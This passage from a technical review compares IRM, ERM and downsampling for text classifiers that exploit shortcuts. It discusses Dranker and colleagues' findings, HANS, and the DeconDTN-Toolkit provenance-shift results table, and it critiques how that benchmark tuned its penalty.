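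Dranker and colleagues set the penalty weight to 10,000 and did not use reversed data to decide when to stop training, which may explain part of the contrast with the 2026 results. The strength of the real signal probably matters more. A model trained without markers reached about 90% accuracy, while the marker was right only 80% of the time, so relying on the marker would have helped ERM less. In a toy version with one-letter "sentences" and 25% label noise, where the shortcut predicted the label better than the real signal did, IRM scored 100% under reversal and ERM scored 0%.

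They also found that IRM needed a strong shortcut, present in many examples, and plenty of data. With less data or fewer affected examples, ERM often did better on the natural shortcuts, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy. This fits the actor-name experiment, where few reviews contained the shortcut. The gains also did not carry over to HANS, a separate test set designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. IRM did slightly worse than ERM on it.

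### When the source itself is the shortcut

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, May 2026) includes a test with genres and studies "provenance shift", in which a model learns to recognise where a text came from and uses that to guess the label. If one hospital contributed mostly notes that mention drug abuse, its abbreviations become a clue. The model fails when that hospital's share of such notes changes. The training and test data come from the same sources, so this is not a test on an unseen domain.

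In the training data, one label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data this ratio was reversed. Tan and colleagues trained all of BERT and compared ERM and IRM with sixteen other methods. One of these, downsampling, discards training texts until the label is equally common in both sources. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the combinations of source and label.

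| Task | What separates the sources | ERM | IRM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Institution | 83 | 85 | 87 |
| Death in hospital | Route of admission | 37 | 40 | 47 |
| Hate speech | Synthetic text or forum posts | 51 | 51 | 61 |
| Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 28 | 31 | 51 |
| Language inference | Fiction or other genres | 36 | 40 | 63 |
| Toxic comments | Whether the comment mentions Black people | 51 | 54 | 72 |

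IRM never scores below ERM, but it scores at most four points higher, while downsampling scores up to 27 points higher than ERM. Downsampling and IRM use the same information, the source and label of each training text.

IRM is also poorly suited to this problem in principle. Suppose that, in both hospitals, a phrase appears in 90% of notes with the label and 10% of those without it. If 20% of notes have the label in one hospital and 80% in the other, the probability that a note with the phrase has the label is 0.69 in the first and 0.97 in the second. The phrase is an equally reliable sign of the label in both hospitals, yet it fails IRM's check because the base rates differ. Tan and colleagues derive a different goal, that predictions should not depend on the source once the label is known. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping the classes balanced in every domain.

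The gap between ERM and IRM may also be small because tuning left IRM's penalty weak. Tan and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on data with the same source–label link as the training data. In the toolkit, which builds on DomainBed, the warm-up chosen for the penalty was longer than the entire training run on four of the six data sets, so the penalty never reached its full weight. On the other two, the penalty weight was only 1.9. The table therefore provides little evidence about what a strong penalty would have done.

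Grunenwald and colleagues did not test any rival methods, but this kind of downsampling would not have helped with their shortcuts. Their labels were already equally common in both source domains, and the misleading words appeared within each domain. To correct for those words, someone would first have had to identify them, and deleting them would then have been simpler than training with IRM.
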